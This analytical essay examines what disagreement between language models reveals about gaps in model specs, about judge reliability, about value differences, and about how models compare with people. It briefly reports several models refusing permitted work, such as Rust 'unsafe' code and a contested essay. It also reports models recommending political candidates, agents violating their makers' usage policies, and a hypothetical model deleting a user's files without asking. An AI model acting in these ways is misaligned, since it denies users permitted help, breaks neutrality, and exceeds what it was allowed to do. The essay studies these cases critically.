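Asking a model to score the replies directly gave inconsistent results, so the scoring had two steps. For each scenario and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus first wrote a range of possible responses to mark the points on the 0-to-6 scale, where 6 favours the value most. Each real reply then got the score of the response it most resembled. The disagreement on a scenario is the larger of two standard deviations:

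D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

Suppose five models answer the question about internet prices and score 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1 on social equity, and 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 on business effectiveness. The standard deviations are 1.67 and 0.49, so D is 1.67. Zhang and colleagues counted a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two models' scores to differ by 3 or more points. More than 70,000 scenarios showed wide divergence across most of the models.

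To test whether disagreement was related to the spec, the researchers used the five OpenAI models, because only OpenAI had published a detailed spec at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole spec and judged whether a reply was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. In the table, a reply fails if a majority of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column covers 1,000 scenarios.

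| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass, some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

All five models failed together 4.6 times as often on scenarios where they strongly disagreed as on random scenarios. In another set of samples, which the researchers sorted by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the rate at which all five failed rose from 0.7% where disagreement was low to 9.7% where it was high. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the spec is clear and five models try very different responses, at least one response should be acceptable, so they suspect a problem with the spec when none is.

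### What the judges disagreed about

The three judges also often disagreed. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 68 to 77% of 5,000 replies. Chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement, so their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, which conflicted with the family's beliefs, but still prepared the children for college. The model replied with a detailed outline of other scientific subjects. o3 judged the reply compliant because the request was permissible and the outline contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because leaving out two well-established theories went against the spec's emphasis on factual accuracy.

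The judges differed only on whether an accurate but deliberately incomplete answer counts as factual. OpenAI could settle this by adding one sentence or an example to the spec. A better reply might also have satisfied both judges by supplying the outline and warning the parent that college biology courses are likely to assume some knowledge of evolution. The disagreement therefore shows that a phrase in the spec is unclear, but not that the spec made a good answer impossible.

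Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not oversights. Claude 4 Sonnet was the strictest judge overall, flagging 48.1% of replies, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. The paper's claim that no judge was consistently stricter than the others is therefore only partly right. But Claude was more lenient than o3 on a reply that explained how a bank might assess loans. o3 faulted the reply for lacking a financial disclaimer, while Claude judged it clear enough that the example was educational.

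Relying on model judges creates problems. o3 judged its own replies and those of its sister models, and it flagged the fewest replies. The all-fail rate also depends on how the judges read the spec. The same three judges assess all five replies to a scenario, so if two of them share an overly strict reading of one phrase, every reply may fail. When one judge's objection was enough to fail a reply, the all-fail rate at the highest levels of disagreement rose from 9.7% to 49.4%.

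Judging errors can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of scenario, which is the best defence of the result. If the judges were equally unreliable on both, their mistakes would tend to shrink the difference. However, scenarios that divide the models are probably harder to judge, so errors may be more common there. People would need to judge a sample of the replies to check this.

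The judges' disagreements may be the more useful result for finding vague wording. Developers use models to grade replies during training, so two graders that interpret a phrase differently can reward opposite behaviour.

### From a disagreement to a gap

The inference from a disagreement to a gap in the spec needs three premises:

1. The developer trained the models to follow the same spec.
2. The training worked wherever the spec gives clear guidance.
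3. The models' answers differ by more than each model's own answers do from run to run.

If all three hold, the spec gives no clear guidance on that request. Zhang and colleagues write in their summary of the study that models trained on similar principles shouldn't diverge sharply unless those principles are contradictory or ambiguous.

The third premise is the easiest to check, by running each model several times. The disagreement score uses only one score per model for each value, so it can't distinguish a consistent difference between models from one model helping in half of its runs and refusing in the other half. The high threshold removes small fluctuations but not a switch between helping and refusing.

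The first premise fails for most pairs of the 12 models, because they come from different developers. On the question about internet prices, Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured charging poorer communities less, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Each may have answered as its developer intended. Only disagreement among the OpenAI models is direct evidence about OpenAI's spec.

Disagreement across companies may show where developers' shared principles of helpfulness, honesty and avoiding harm don't give an answer. In the table, the all-fail rate was more than three times as high in the 12-model set as in random scenarios, which offers some support for this interpretation. But a difference between two companies' models could equally mean that each company's spec is clear and the two specs conflict.

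The study found that a model's value priorities depend strongly on its developer. Claude 4 Opus listed the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others in the high-disagreement scenarios, and software sorted these values into 26 categories. Claude models most often stood out for ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models for efficiency and technical excellence, and Gemini and Grok for emotional depth. Models did not group clearly by company on business effectiveness, personal growth, or social equity, although some expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others.

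If a gap in the rules simply left each model to behave arbitrarily, models from one company should not resemble each other so much. Something they share must be filling the gap, such as training data, human ratings or the spec itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers have given less thought to the values without a company pattern, which is plausible but untested. The profiles may also favour distinctions that matter to Claude, because the list of values came from Claude's conversations and a Claude model did the labelling. (Whether such priorities amount to stable moral differences is a separate question.)

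### When the rule is clear and the models still differ

The second premise, that training works wherever the spec is clear, is the weakest. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from its spec:

- Training can lag behind changes to the document.
- It can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour.
- It can't cover every situation.
- A model may learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then go wrong in a new situation.

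None of these requires a fault in the wording.

Some of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues describe have causes other than gaps in the rules. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology but Claude 4 Sonnet did not, because Anthropic had added a separate safety filter to Opus. Some larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, apparently mistaking a routine feature for a security risk, while smaller models helped. When an undecided voter asked whom to vote for, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. The researchers treat both recommendations as clear violations of political neutrality.

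Audits measure how often models fall short of written rules. *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, covered 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% overall, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation and on regulated advice (such as medical or legal).

Such a score is easier to interpret alongside other developers' models' scores on the same document. If Claude followed OpenAI's spec as closely as OpenAI's own models did, a high score might reflect only the good behaviour that all developers aim for. If a model scored much higher on its own developer's document than on a rival's, that would be stronger evidence that its developer's document had shaped it.

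OpenAI released its own tests in March 2026, covering as many of the spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. It reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If these are shares of the same tests, then on at least 17% of the tests GPT-5 Thinking passed and GPT-4o failed. On those tests, the spec was clear enough for a grader to pass one model and fail the other. OpenAI notes that the spec had changed since it trained the older models, which explains some of the difference. The change is also a reason to doubt the premise that two models from one company learned from the same version of its rules.

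*Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) found an even wider spread among 16 models, which it tested in scenarios that their own makers' usage policies partly prohibit. Every model did things its maker forbids, at rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nine did so in most runs. This is weaker evidence than it seems that models can differ greatly even where the rules are clear, because a usage policy is addressed to the people who use a model, and the developer may never have trained the model to enforce it. A spec describes the model's own behaviour, so the gap between text and training should be smaller.

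Disagreement can still be a useful hint even if the second premise often fails. Suppose 10% of scenarios fall into a real gap in the spec, and models disagree sharply on half of these but on only 10% of the rest. Disagreement then occurs in 5% + 9% = 14% of scenarios. Of these disagreements, 5/14, or 36%, involve a real gap, and the other 64% have another cause. Someone revising the spec would still find gaps 3.6 times as often by reading these scenarios as by reading random ones.

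Knowing what the developer did helps to distinguish a gap in the rules from a failure of training. For example, if a record showed that the developer had never trained the model on a particular rule, that would explain a violation without any fault in the rule's wording. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* considers both evidence from a model's behaviour and evidence about the developer's process, and finds significant gaps in the available evidence of each kind.

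### What would count against the spec, and what would clear it

The 4.6-fold rise in the all-fail rate is the study's main evidence that disagreement reveals faults in the spec. But all models failed in only about 5% of the high-disagreement scenarios. In 77%, at least one model passed and at least one failed. The simplest explanation for such a split is that the spec was clear enough to separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, but some models hadn't learned to follow it.

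In the study's defense, a majority vote among judges with a kappa of 0.42 can make a vague rule look clear. That is a reason to doubt the mixed results, but it applies equally to the all-fail results.

The rise in scenarios where all five models fail also looks less striking next to the general rise in failures. At least one model failed in 23.9% of random scenarios and 82.1% of those with high disagreement among OpenAI's models. Of the scenarios where at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6% of the random ones (about 11 of 239) and 6.2% of the high-disagreement ones (about 51 of 821), a difference small enough to be chance. All five models may therefore fail more often in high-disagreement scenarios mainly because those scenarios are harder for every model.

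An acceptable answer may exist even when all five models fail, because their responses can err in opposite directions. Asked for the paragraph about cloud costs, one model might promise the board a guaranteed saving, which is misleading, and another might refuse to write anything, which is unhelpful. Their scores would be far apart and both could fail, even though a short, confident paragraph without the false guarantee would comply. Zhang and colleagues' best reply would be that disagreement ought to make all-fail results rarer, since varied responses are more likely to include a good one. This is true if the responses cover the good one, but they may instead fall on either side of it, as in this example.

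It is also unclear what result for a single scenario would have shown that the spec was not at fault. Zhang and colleagues suspected a contradiction or vague wording when the models disagreed and all failed, and concluded that the spec lacked detail when they disagreed and all passed. In their example of the second case, a user in a dangerous area wants to build weapons for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed them all, although some replies were clearly more useful.

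Agreement between models could also reveal a problem in the spec. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues saw this as a conflict between the spec's commitment to accuracy and its commitment to presenting any point of view. They pointed to an example in the spec where the model helps plan a tobacco company without moralising. The refusals could instead be an ordinary training failure, with the models refusing something the spec allows. The tobacco example is also a weak parallel, because a business plan doesn't require false claims about health.

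The data could have disproved the study's statistical claim, since the all-fail rate could have been the same at every level of disagreement. The study didn't test its explanation of individual cases in this way. A fairer test would ask people to mark which requests the spec settles before they see any model's answer, and then check whether the models disagree more on the others. Zhang and colleagues say that they can't conclude that gaps in the spec are the only cause of the differences, and that pretraining data and training methods probably contribute.

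### When developers leave room for judgment

A developer that wants less disagreement can write more detailed rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* takes this approach to classifying harmful conversations. Its definition of harassment alone runs to more than 300 lines, and each rule is there to settle some borderline case. The document is meant to determine the label without relying on the labeller's opinions. Three leading models still produced the 191 disagreements mentioned earlier, mostly over ambiguous cases. A chatbot also has to decide what to write, not just choose a label, so a spec with that much detail on every subject would be enormous.

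OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganises the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules and kept most of the others as defaults that users and developers can change. Firm limits remain where people need protection. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

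It is unclear how much this changes in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new document similar to the old one, but points out that the five values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, models could agree on every example in the document and still disagree on the requests where guidance matters most.

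Mowshowitz quotes a passage that shows what discretion might look like. A user may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. Suppose one model writes the email and suggests waiting until morning to send it, while another asks, before writing anything, whether the user wants to wait. Both responses seem to fit the passage. If a third model refuses to write the email because it predicts the user will regret it, it replaces the user's judgment with its own, which the passage rules out.

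Disagreement between the first two models is therefore an acceptable result of the policy, and the third model's refusal is a failure to follow it. To distinguish acceptable disagreement from failure in general, the developer would have to decide which responses it would accept before looking at its models' responses. If several of the spec's writers did this separately and accepted different responses, that would be better evidence of a gap in the spec than any disagreement between models.

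Even acceptable variation is a problem for users, because they can't predict what they will get. In March 2026, OpenAI argued that ambiguity causes bigger problems as models grow more capable, and listed cases where "different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among its reasons for revising the spec. It hardly matters if two models phrase a warning differently, but if one deletes a user's files without asking and the other checks first, the user needs to know which to expect. The considerations in OpenAI's rubric for such actions may be enough to explain what each model did, but they don't guarantee that both will do the same thing.

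All the models in the stress test predate the October revision, so the test's disagreement rates can't show whether the new spec produces more disagreement. OpenAI could find out by training two copies of one model, one on each version of the spec, and giving both the same scenarios over several runs. It would also need a second pair, both trained on a single version but with different random seeds, since D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that such a pair would disagree on some scenarios anyway.

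## Disagreement as a difference in values

Two models can disagree because their developers wanted different things, even when neither model has made a mistake and neither developer's spec has a gap. Suppose a user writes, "My friend spent five years on a novel and wants my opinion. I think it's bad. Should I say so?" Model A always answers yes because a friend deserves the truth, while Model B always answers no because the truth would hurt and the book is already finished. The models seem to differ only on whether honesty or kindness matters more.

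People often call this kind of variety pluralism, but the word has several meanings, and most of them don't apply just because models disagree.

### Four meanings of pluralism

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to another or to some higher value. Monists believe that only one thing ultimately matters, such as well-being, so honesty and kindness count only as means to it. Isaiah Berlin's *The Pursuit of the Ideal* gives an example much like that of the novel, with one person who believes in always telling the truth and another who thinks the truth is sometimes too painful. Berlin argued that values can clash in this way without some being true and others false. On stronger versions of pluralism, some of these conflicts have no single correct answer. Value pluralism doesn't imply that all rankings of values are equally good, according to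 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006). A pluralist can still condemn someone who praises the novel to borrow money from its author.

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "reasonable pluralism" for a kind of disagreement among people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains his argument that people in a free society will always have conflicting views about how to live, and that they need not be irrational to do so. He attributed this to "burdens of judgment", which include complex evidence and differences in life experience. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* notes that this explanation doesn't depend on value pluralism, so a monist can accept it too. Two people who both believe that only well-being matters could still disagree about whether the truth would do the novelist any good.

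Models with different priorities are a third kind of pluralism, but their existence is a fact about products and supports neither philosophical view. A developer could train a model to defend a ranking of values that no careful person would accept, so disagreement between two models is not evidence that both positions are reasonable.

Finally, a single model can represent many views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways of doing this:

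- An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.)
- A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked to.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Each form needs its own evidence, according to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). For example, a model may change its answers when a user asks for a Buddhist perspective, but it is steerable only if the new answers represent that perspective faithfully.

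The disagreement rate reveals little about whether the individual models are pluralist. Suppose that 60% of people would tell the novelist the truth, and compare four groups of ten models:

| Group of ten models | Average disagreement rate | Is each model pluralist? |
|---|---|---|
| Six always advise honesty and four always advise tact | 53% | No |
| Ten copies of a model that explains both positions | 0% | Yes (Overton) |
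| Ten copies of a model that follows the user's stated outlook | 0% | Yes (steerable) |
| Ten copies of a model that advises honesty in 60% of runs | 48% | Yes (distributional) |

The first group is the most varied, but anyone who uses one of its models hears only one side. In the second group, every user hears both sides, although the models never disagree. Training one model to do this is feasible, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach a single small model to present several defensible views. The copies in the last group disagree nearly as often as the models in the first, but only because of sampling.

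### Conditions for a difference in values

Four conditions help to separate a consistent difference in how models rank values from other kinds of disagreement:

- Stability: the difference persists across repeated runs and equivalent wordings.
- Agreement on the facts: it remains when both models accept the same facts.
- Matching reasons: the reasons that each model gives fit the ranking that its answers suggest.
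- Prediction: the ranking predicts the models' answers to new cases.

A model that refuses to discuss a topic may meet the first condition without having a position on it. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, asked 20 models to rate how justifiable various actions were. Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, refused some items, such as abortion, in all 20 runs. But Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and ERNIE-4.5 answered when the system prompt gave them a Chinese or American nationality, so their refusals were not a fixed position on abortion.

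A refusal could still reflect a different value, such as neutrality. If so, the model should also decline other contested questions and give neutrality as its reason. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about China and the United States in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite took no side in 80% of its answers about China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, but in only 27% of those about trade. When it did take a side, it leaned strongly towards China. This looks more like caution about particular topics than a general commitment to neutrality.

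A false factual belief can meet every condition except agreement on the facts. Suppose model C answers that a doctor shouldn't tell a patient how ill he is, because it believes bad news shortens patients' lives, while model D answers that the doctor should. C might give the same answer and reason in a hundred runs, and the belief would predict its advice about other patients. To test for a difference in values, a researcher could add to the prompt that the news won't affect how long the patient lives. If C then changes its answer, the models disagreed about the medical facts. If C still answers no because the news would upset the patient, a difference in values is more likely.

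Models A and B, which disagreed about the novel, could meet all four conditions. A simple way to describe their difference is to give each model a weight w for honesty and score each possible reply:

score = w × honesty + (1 − w) × kindness

Suppose a friend has baked a terrible cake. "It was bad" scores 1 for honesty and 0 for kindness, "It was good" scores 0 and 1, and "It wasn't amazing" scores 0.6 for both. If A gives honesty a weight of 0.8 and kindness the remaining 0.2, the three replies score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, so A says the cake was bad. If B gives honesty a weight of 0.3, they score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, so B says it was good. A model that weighted the two equally would choose "It wasn't amazing".

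We can use these weights to predict answers to other questions. A should also be blunt about a bad poem, and both models should praise an excellent cake, because honesty and kindness don't conflict when the cake is good. If A were blunt about bad cakes but flattering about bad poems, a single ranking of honesty and kindness would not explain its answers.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimated weights of this kind for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Gemini and OpenAI models. Each model read about a speaker's private one-to-five-star rating of something a friend had made and chose one of eight things to say. Their formula also included a weight for how the speaker wants to come across. The fitted weights predicted answers the researchers had set aside with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with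 0.06 for random weights.

Random weights are a weak baseline, and the held-out answers came from the same kind of story. The result therefore supports prediction within a narrow range of cases, but it doesn't show that a model that is honest about cakes would be honest about a medical diagnosis. The weights also depended on the configuration, and versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on being informative than on being kind.

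### Same verdict, different reasons

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested how much models' moral verdicts differ and whether reasoning changes them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B judged each of 100 scenarios six times, three with little or no reasoning ("instant" mode) and three with the provider's reasoning turned on. The models also named the ethical theory behind each verdict. Agreement on the verdicts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.781 in instant mode and 0.789 with reasoning.

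Despite this high average, agreement varied sharply between scenarios. In instant mode, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, and at least one differed on the other 21. The disputed scenarios included pushing someone in front of a trolley to save five people, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, and editing the genes of embryos. Alpha was 1 on the unanimous scenarios and 0.08 on the disputed ones.

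Madur acknowledges that the contrast is partly mechanical, because the models' answers determined which scenarios went into each group. When five yes-or-no verdicts aren't unanimous, at most 6 of the 10 pairs can match, so alpha for the disputed group could not have been much above 0.2. The disputed scenarios averaged 5.4 matching pairs, so about 15 of the 21 had a single dissenting model and about six split three to two.

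With reasoning, the average on the disputed scenarios rose to 6.7 matching pairs and alpha to 0.23. Some increase was likely anyway, because scenarios chosen for disagreement usually show less of it when measured again, even in the same mode. Four of the 79 unanimous scenarios became disputed with reasoning. Madur treats the improvement as only suggestive, since it would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The average amount of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

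The verdicts were fairly stable. Every model, in both modes, gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, and no configuration's verdicts varied between runs on more than seven of the 100 scenarios. The stated reasons were less stable, since turning on reasoning changed a model's usual verdict on 1 to 9% of scenarios but its named theory on 9 to 19%. A model can therefore keep its verdict while switching from an appeal to consequences to an appeal to duty, so the named theory is weak evidence of how the model ranks values. The study also didn't test whether the models would still disagree if they agreed on the facts. This matters for subjects such as predictive policing, where much depends on whether the software works.

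Matching verdicts can hide differences in values. Machidon and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89% of items. But in cases about duties, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, while the models cited it much less and more often appealed to harm, respect and justice.

Such a difference could produce opposite verdicts in a new case. Suppose someone promised a friend something, the friend has since died, and nobody else knows about the promise. A judge who objects to broken promises mainly because they cause harm might see nothing wrong with breaking this one, but a judge who values promise-keeping for its own sake would object. Machidon and colleagues didn't test whether the reasons predict verdicts in new cases.

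Their results are mainly evidence that models differ from people. In everyday moral cases, the overlap between the principles that the three leading models cited was 0.687, compared with 0.350 between models and people. The models also differed somewhat from each other. Claude and Gemini matched the human verdicts about equally often, but Gemini's reasons were further from the human ones. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a similar pattern in one area of organisational decision-making, where models with similar accuracy followed the organisation's decision process to very different degrees.

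### Differences by developer and language

An updated version of Guey and colleagues' study of China and the United States covers 11 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models responded to statements on seven subjects, such as whether a formal American promise to defend Taiwan would make the region more or less stable. The researchers put each statement and its reverse to every model 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, with varied introductions. They scored the answers from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States).

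Averaging a model's positions on a statement and its reversal cancels any tendency to agree. Mistral Small and Qwen3.6 Plus changed position by the same amount when the statement was reversed, but Mistral's average was close to neutral (+0.05), while Qwen's was −0.73.

The five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the five American ones +0.12, and every Chinese model scored below every American one. The gap was 1.50 points on Taiwan but 0.14 on the dominance of the dollar. Language mattered about as much as the developer's country. The answers of all 11 models shifted towards China in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points, compared with 0.12 in Portuguese.

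None of the models took exactly the same position in both languages. However, the gap between the Chinese and American models was similar in each language, so the difference between the groups was more stable than any one model's position. It is much less clear whether this gap reflects a difference in values. Many of the statements are predictions, and two models that care equally about peace could disagree about whether an American promise would preserve it. Guey and colleagues call a lean that persists after the reversal "conviction", but a false factual belief would persist too. The study also included only one model per developer, so it can't separate a country's influence from a company's.

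The developer's country seems to matter less on more general moral questions. Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys, one about moral principles such as loyalty and fairness, and one about whether actions such as divorce are justifiable. All 20 models answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. The developer's country had no detectable effect on this similarity in the first survey and only a small effect in the second. Asking in Chinese or assigning the models a Chinese nationality also had little effect. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the contrast suggests that the national split in Guey and colleagues' results is limited to particular political topics and doesn't extend to morality in general.

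Models from the same country can also differ politically. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that American companies' models differed in how strongly their descriptions of political figures reflected progressive values.

The language of a question can also change a model's moral verdict without changing how the model argues for it. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Native speakers of each language supplied the reference answers for one set of questions. Scored against those answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi.

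The researchers also analysed the best model's explanations, which were based mainly on consequences in five of the languages and on duty in Hindi. The model was Qwen3.5-27B. They conclude that changing the language alters the verdicts much more than the underlying moral outlook. The models may score low in Hindi because they understand it less well. If so, much of the difference between languages is error, and explaining the case more clearly should reduce it.

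### Values or trained responses

If a value is a stable tendency to weigh considerations in a certain way, two models that meet the four conditions have different values. We judge people's values by such tendencies too. For example, we conclude that someone values honesty because they tell the truth when it is awkward, give honesty as their reason and do the same in new situations. Some people would object that a language model has no values, only patterns of response that it learned in training. But upbringing helps to produce people's values, so a tendency can be a value even if training produced it.

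Murthy and colleagues offer some support for this view. They followed smaller models through training on human or artificial preferences and found that the weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model and its pretraining data seemed to affect the final weights more than the preference data or the training method did.

The strongest evidence against reading disagreement as a difference in values is how easily a prompt can change a model's answers. When Murthy and colleagues told models to be informative or to make the listener feel good, the weight the models gave each goal shifted more sharply than people's did under similar instructions. In Haslett and colleagues' study, one sentence about nationality made some models answer questions they had always refused. A sceptic could say that a model has learned how different kinds of speaker would answer, and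 that the prompt selects one of them.

People also adapt to instructions, but an actor playing a flatterer still has a private opinion of the cake he praises. It is unclear whether a model has anything comparable, and its answers alone can't show whether it does. Regret raises the same problem. The philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that someone who makes the right choice can still reasonably regret the value they gave up. For example, a person who rightly spares a novelist's feelings may regret not being honest. A model can also write that it regrets this, but the sentence may be just another trained response.

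The evidence supports the modest claim that some models have different default priorities in a given configuration. Whether or not the models care about anything, this is enough to predict their answers to similar questions, warn users about the difference and hold developers responsible for it.

Other conclusions need more evidence. To predict that a model will keep putting honesty first during long independent work, a researcher would have to show that this priority holds under new instructions and in unfamiliar situations. To argue that a model's dissent deserves the respect Rawls thought we owe to reasonable people, the researcher would have to show that the model holds a view of its own and reached it by something like careful judgement. Claiming that the model, and not its developer, is responsible for the view would require the same evidence.

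### Whether such differences are desirable

Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values, partly because users with different values need systems they can adapt. Another reason is that common training methods fit a model to average human preferences and treat variation between people as noise. They also warn that unfairness increases when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

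Differences in values between developers' models can offer some protection against a single bias deciding every case. Suppose ten employers use language models to screen applicants, and one applicant left work for six years to care for a parent. The employers will all reject her if they all use a model that puts an unbroken work history first, but she may get an interview if some use a model that gives more weight to other experience. Bias in one developer's model is also easier to notice when people can compare that model with others.

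The main objection to the argument from choice is that few people choose a model for its values. Most use whichever one came with their phone or their employer's software. Two students who ask whether to report a friend for cheating may get opposite advice just because they own different phones. Human advisers differ too, but each influences far fewer people. The argument therefore works only if users know how the models differ and can easily switch.

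The objection is stronger when a model makes decisions that people have to accept. Philosophers who defend public reason hold that the rules governing people's common life should be justifiable to everyone bound by them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains. Most of this debate concerns laws and political institutions, but a similar standard seems reasonable for a public agency that uses language models. If two of its offices use different models to decide whether someone had a good excuse for missing an appointment, claimants with the same excuse could be treated differently just because of the software their office uses. Even if both models' priorities are reasonable, the agency should choose one rule and make sure both offices apply it.

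For advice, a single pluralistic model could reduce the unfairness without removing choice. An Overton pluralistic model would give both students the arguments for and against reporting the friend. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may create false balance if it includes views with little support. A steerable model would let each student choose a perspective, but the developer would still decide which perspectives to allow and how the model answers users who don't choose one.

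If everyone used the same pluralist model, one company would set those limits for all of them. Competing developers can prevent this only if their models really differ. In Haslett and colleagues' study, American and Chinese models had much the same moral outlook.

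## How far models differ compared with people

A disagreement rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often people disagree on the same questions. Suppose two models give different answers to 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If the questions are school arithmetic, 20% is alarming. But if they are moral dilemmas, and 70% of people choose one answer to each and 30% the other, two people picked at random would differ on an average of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of them, so the models agree more often than two people would.

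The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. Researchers usually pay annotators and give them written instructions much like the models' prompt. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (July 2026), Kazuki Nakayashiki and Keisuke Watanabe argue that shared instructions make people's answers more alike. Two annotators told to mark an article's main claims will probably agree more than two people who read it for their own purposes. A study that uses such annotators overstates how much people normally agree, which makes the models look less unusual than they are.

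Paid annotators may also get their answers from a language model. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) report that they collected answers from online workers in a small pilot but left out the results because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

### What readers highlight

Nakayashiki and Watanabe instead used passages that people had highlighted for their own reasons on a web service that one of the researchers runs. The data cover 120 public web documents and 2,523 sets of highlights, each made by one reader in one document. The service hides other readers' highlights by default, so most readers probably chose independently, although the researchers couldn't verify this.

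Eighteen models from 11 companies ranked the sentences of each document by importance, and the study kept the top 20% of each ranking, or 14 of 70 sentences for the median document. The study then drew the same number of sentences at random from each reader's highlights, excluding readers who had highlighted fewer.

Two readers who both mark short sentences near the start will share some of them even if they care about different things. The baseline removes this kind of overlap. A program replaces each chosen sentence with a random one from a similar place in the document and of similar length, then counts how many sentences the two new sets share. It does this many times to find the expected overlap:

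excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences expected) / sentences chosen

On the median document, two readers share 4.1 of their 14 sentences, 0.6 more than the baseline predicts (3.5), which gives an excess of +0.04. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share 8.7 sentences, 2.8 more than the baseline predicts (5.9), which gives an excess of +0.20.

| Comparison | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two readers | +0.040 |
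| Two small models (median) | +0.041 |
| Any two models (median of 153 pairs) | +0.093 |
| GPT-4o with itself | +0.101 |
| GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 5 | +0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 with itself | +0.272 |

The median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed five times as much as two readers, but they were more alike than 93% of pairs, so the median better represents models in general. Older sentence-ranking algorithms had a median excess agreement of −0.002 with each other, so not just any two programs would agree this much.

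Newer models agreed with each other more. The excess agreement was +0.056 for two models from 2024 and +0.178 for two from 2026. Models' agreement with readers also rose, from +0.013 to +0.037, and the higher figure is about the same as the agreement between two readers. The 2026 models in the study also tended to be larger, and most were not open-weight, so the study can't show which of these differences explains the rise. Four GPT models released after the main analysis showed no steady rise with release date, but their releases span only a few months.

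No model agreed with readers clearly more than readers agreed with each other, although a model could mathematically do so. In the dilemmas example, a model that always gave the majority answer would match a random person 70% of the time, while two people would match each other 58% of the time. In the highlighting data, agreement between the consensus of six readers and another reader was about +0.056. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached +0.047, which is close to the most that predicting the typical reader could achieve.

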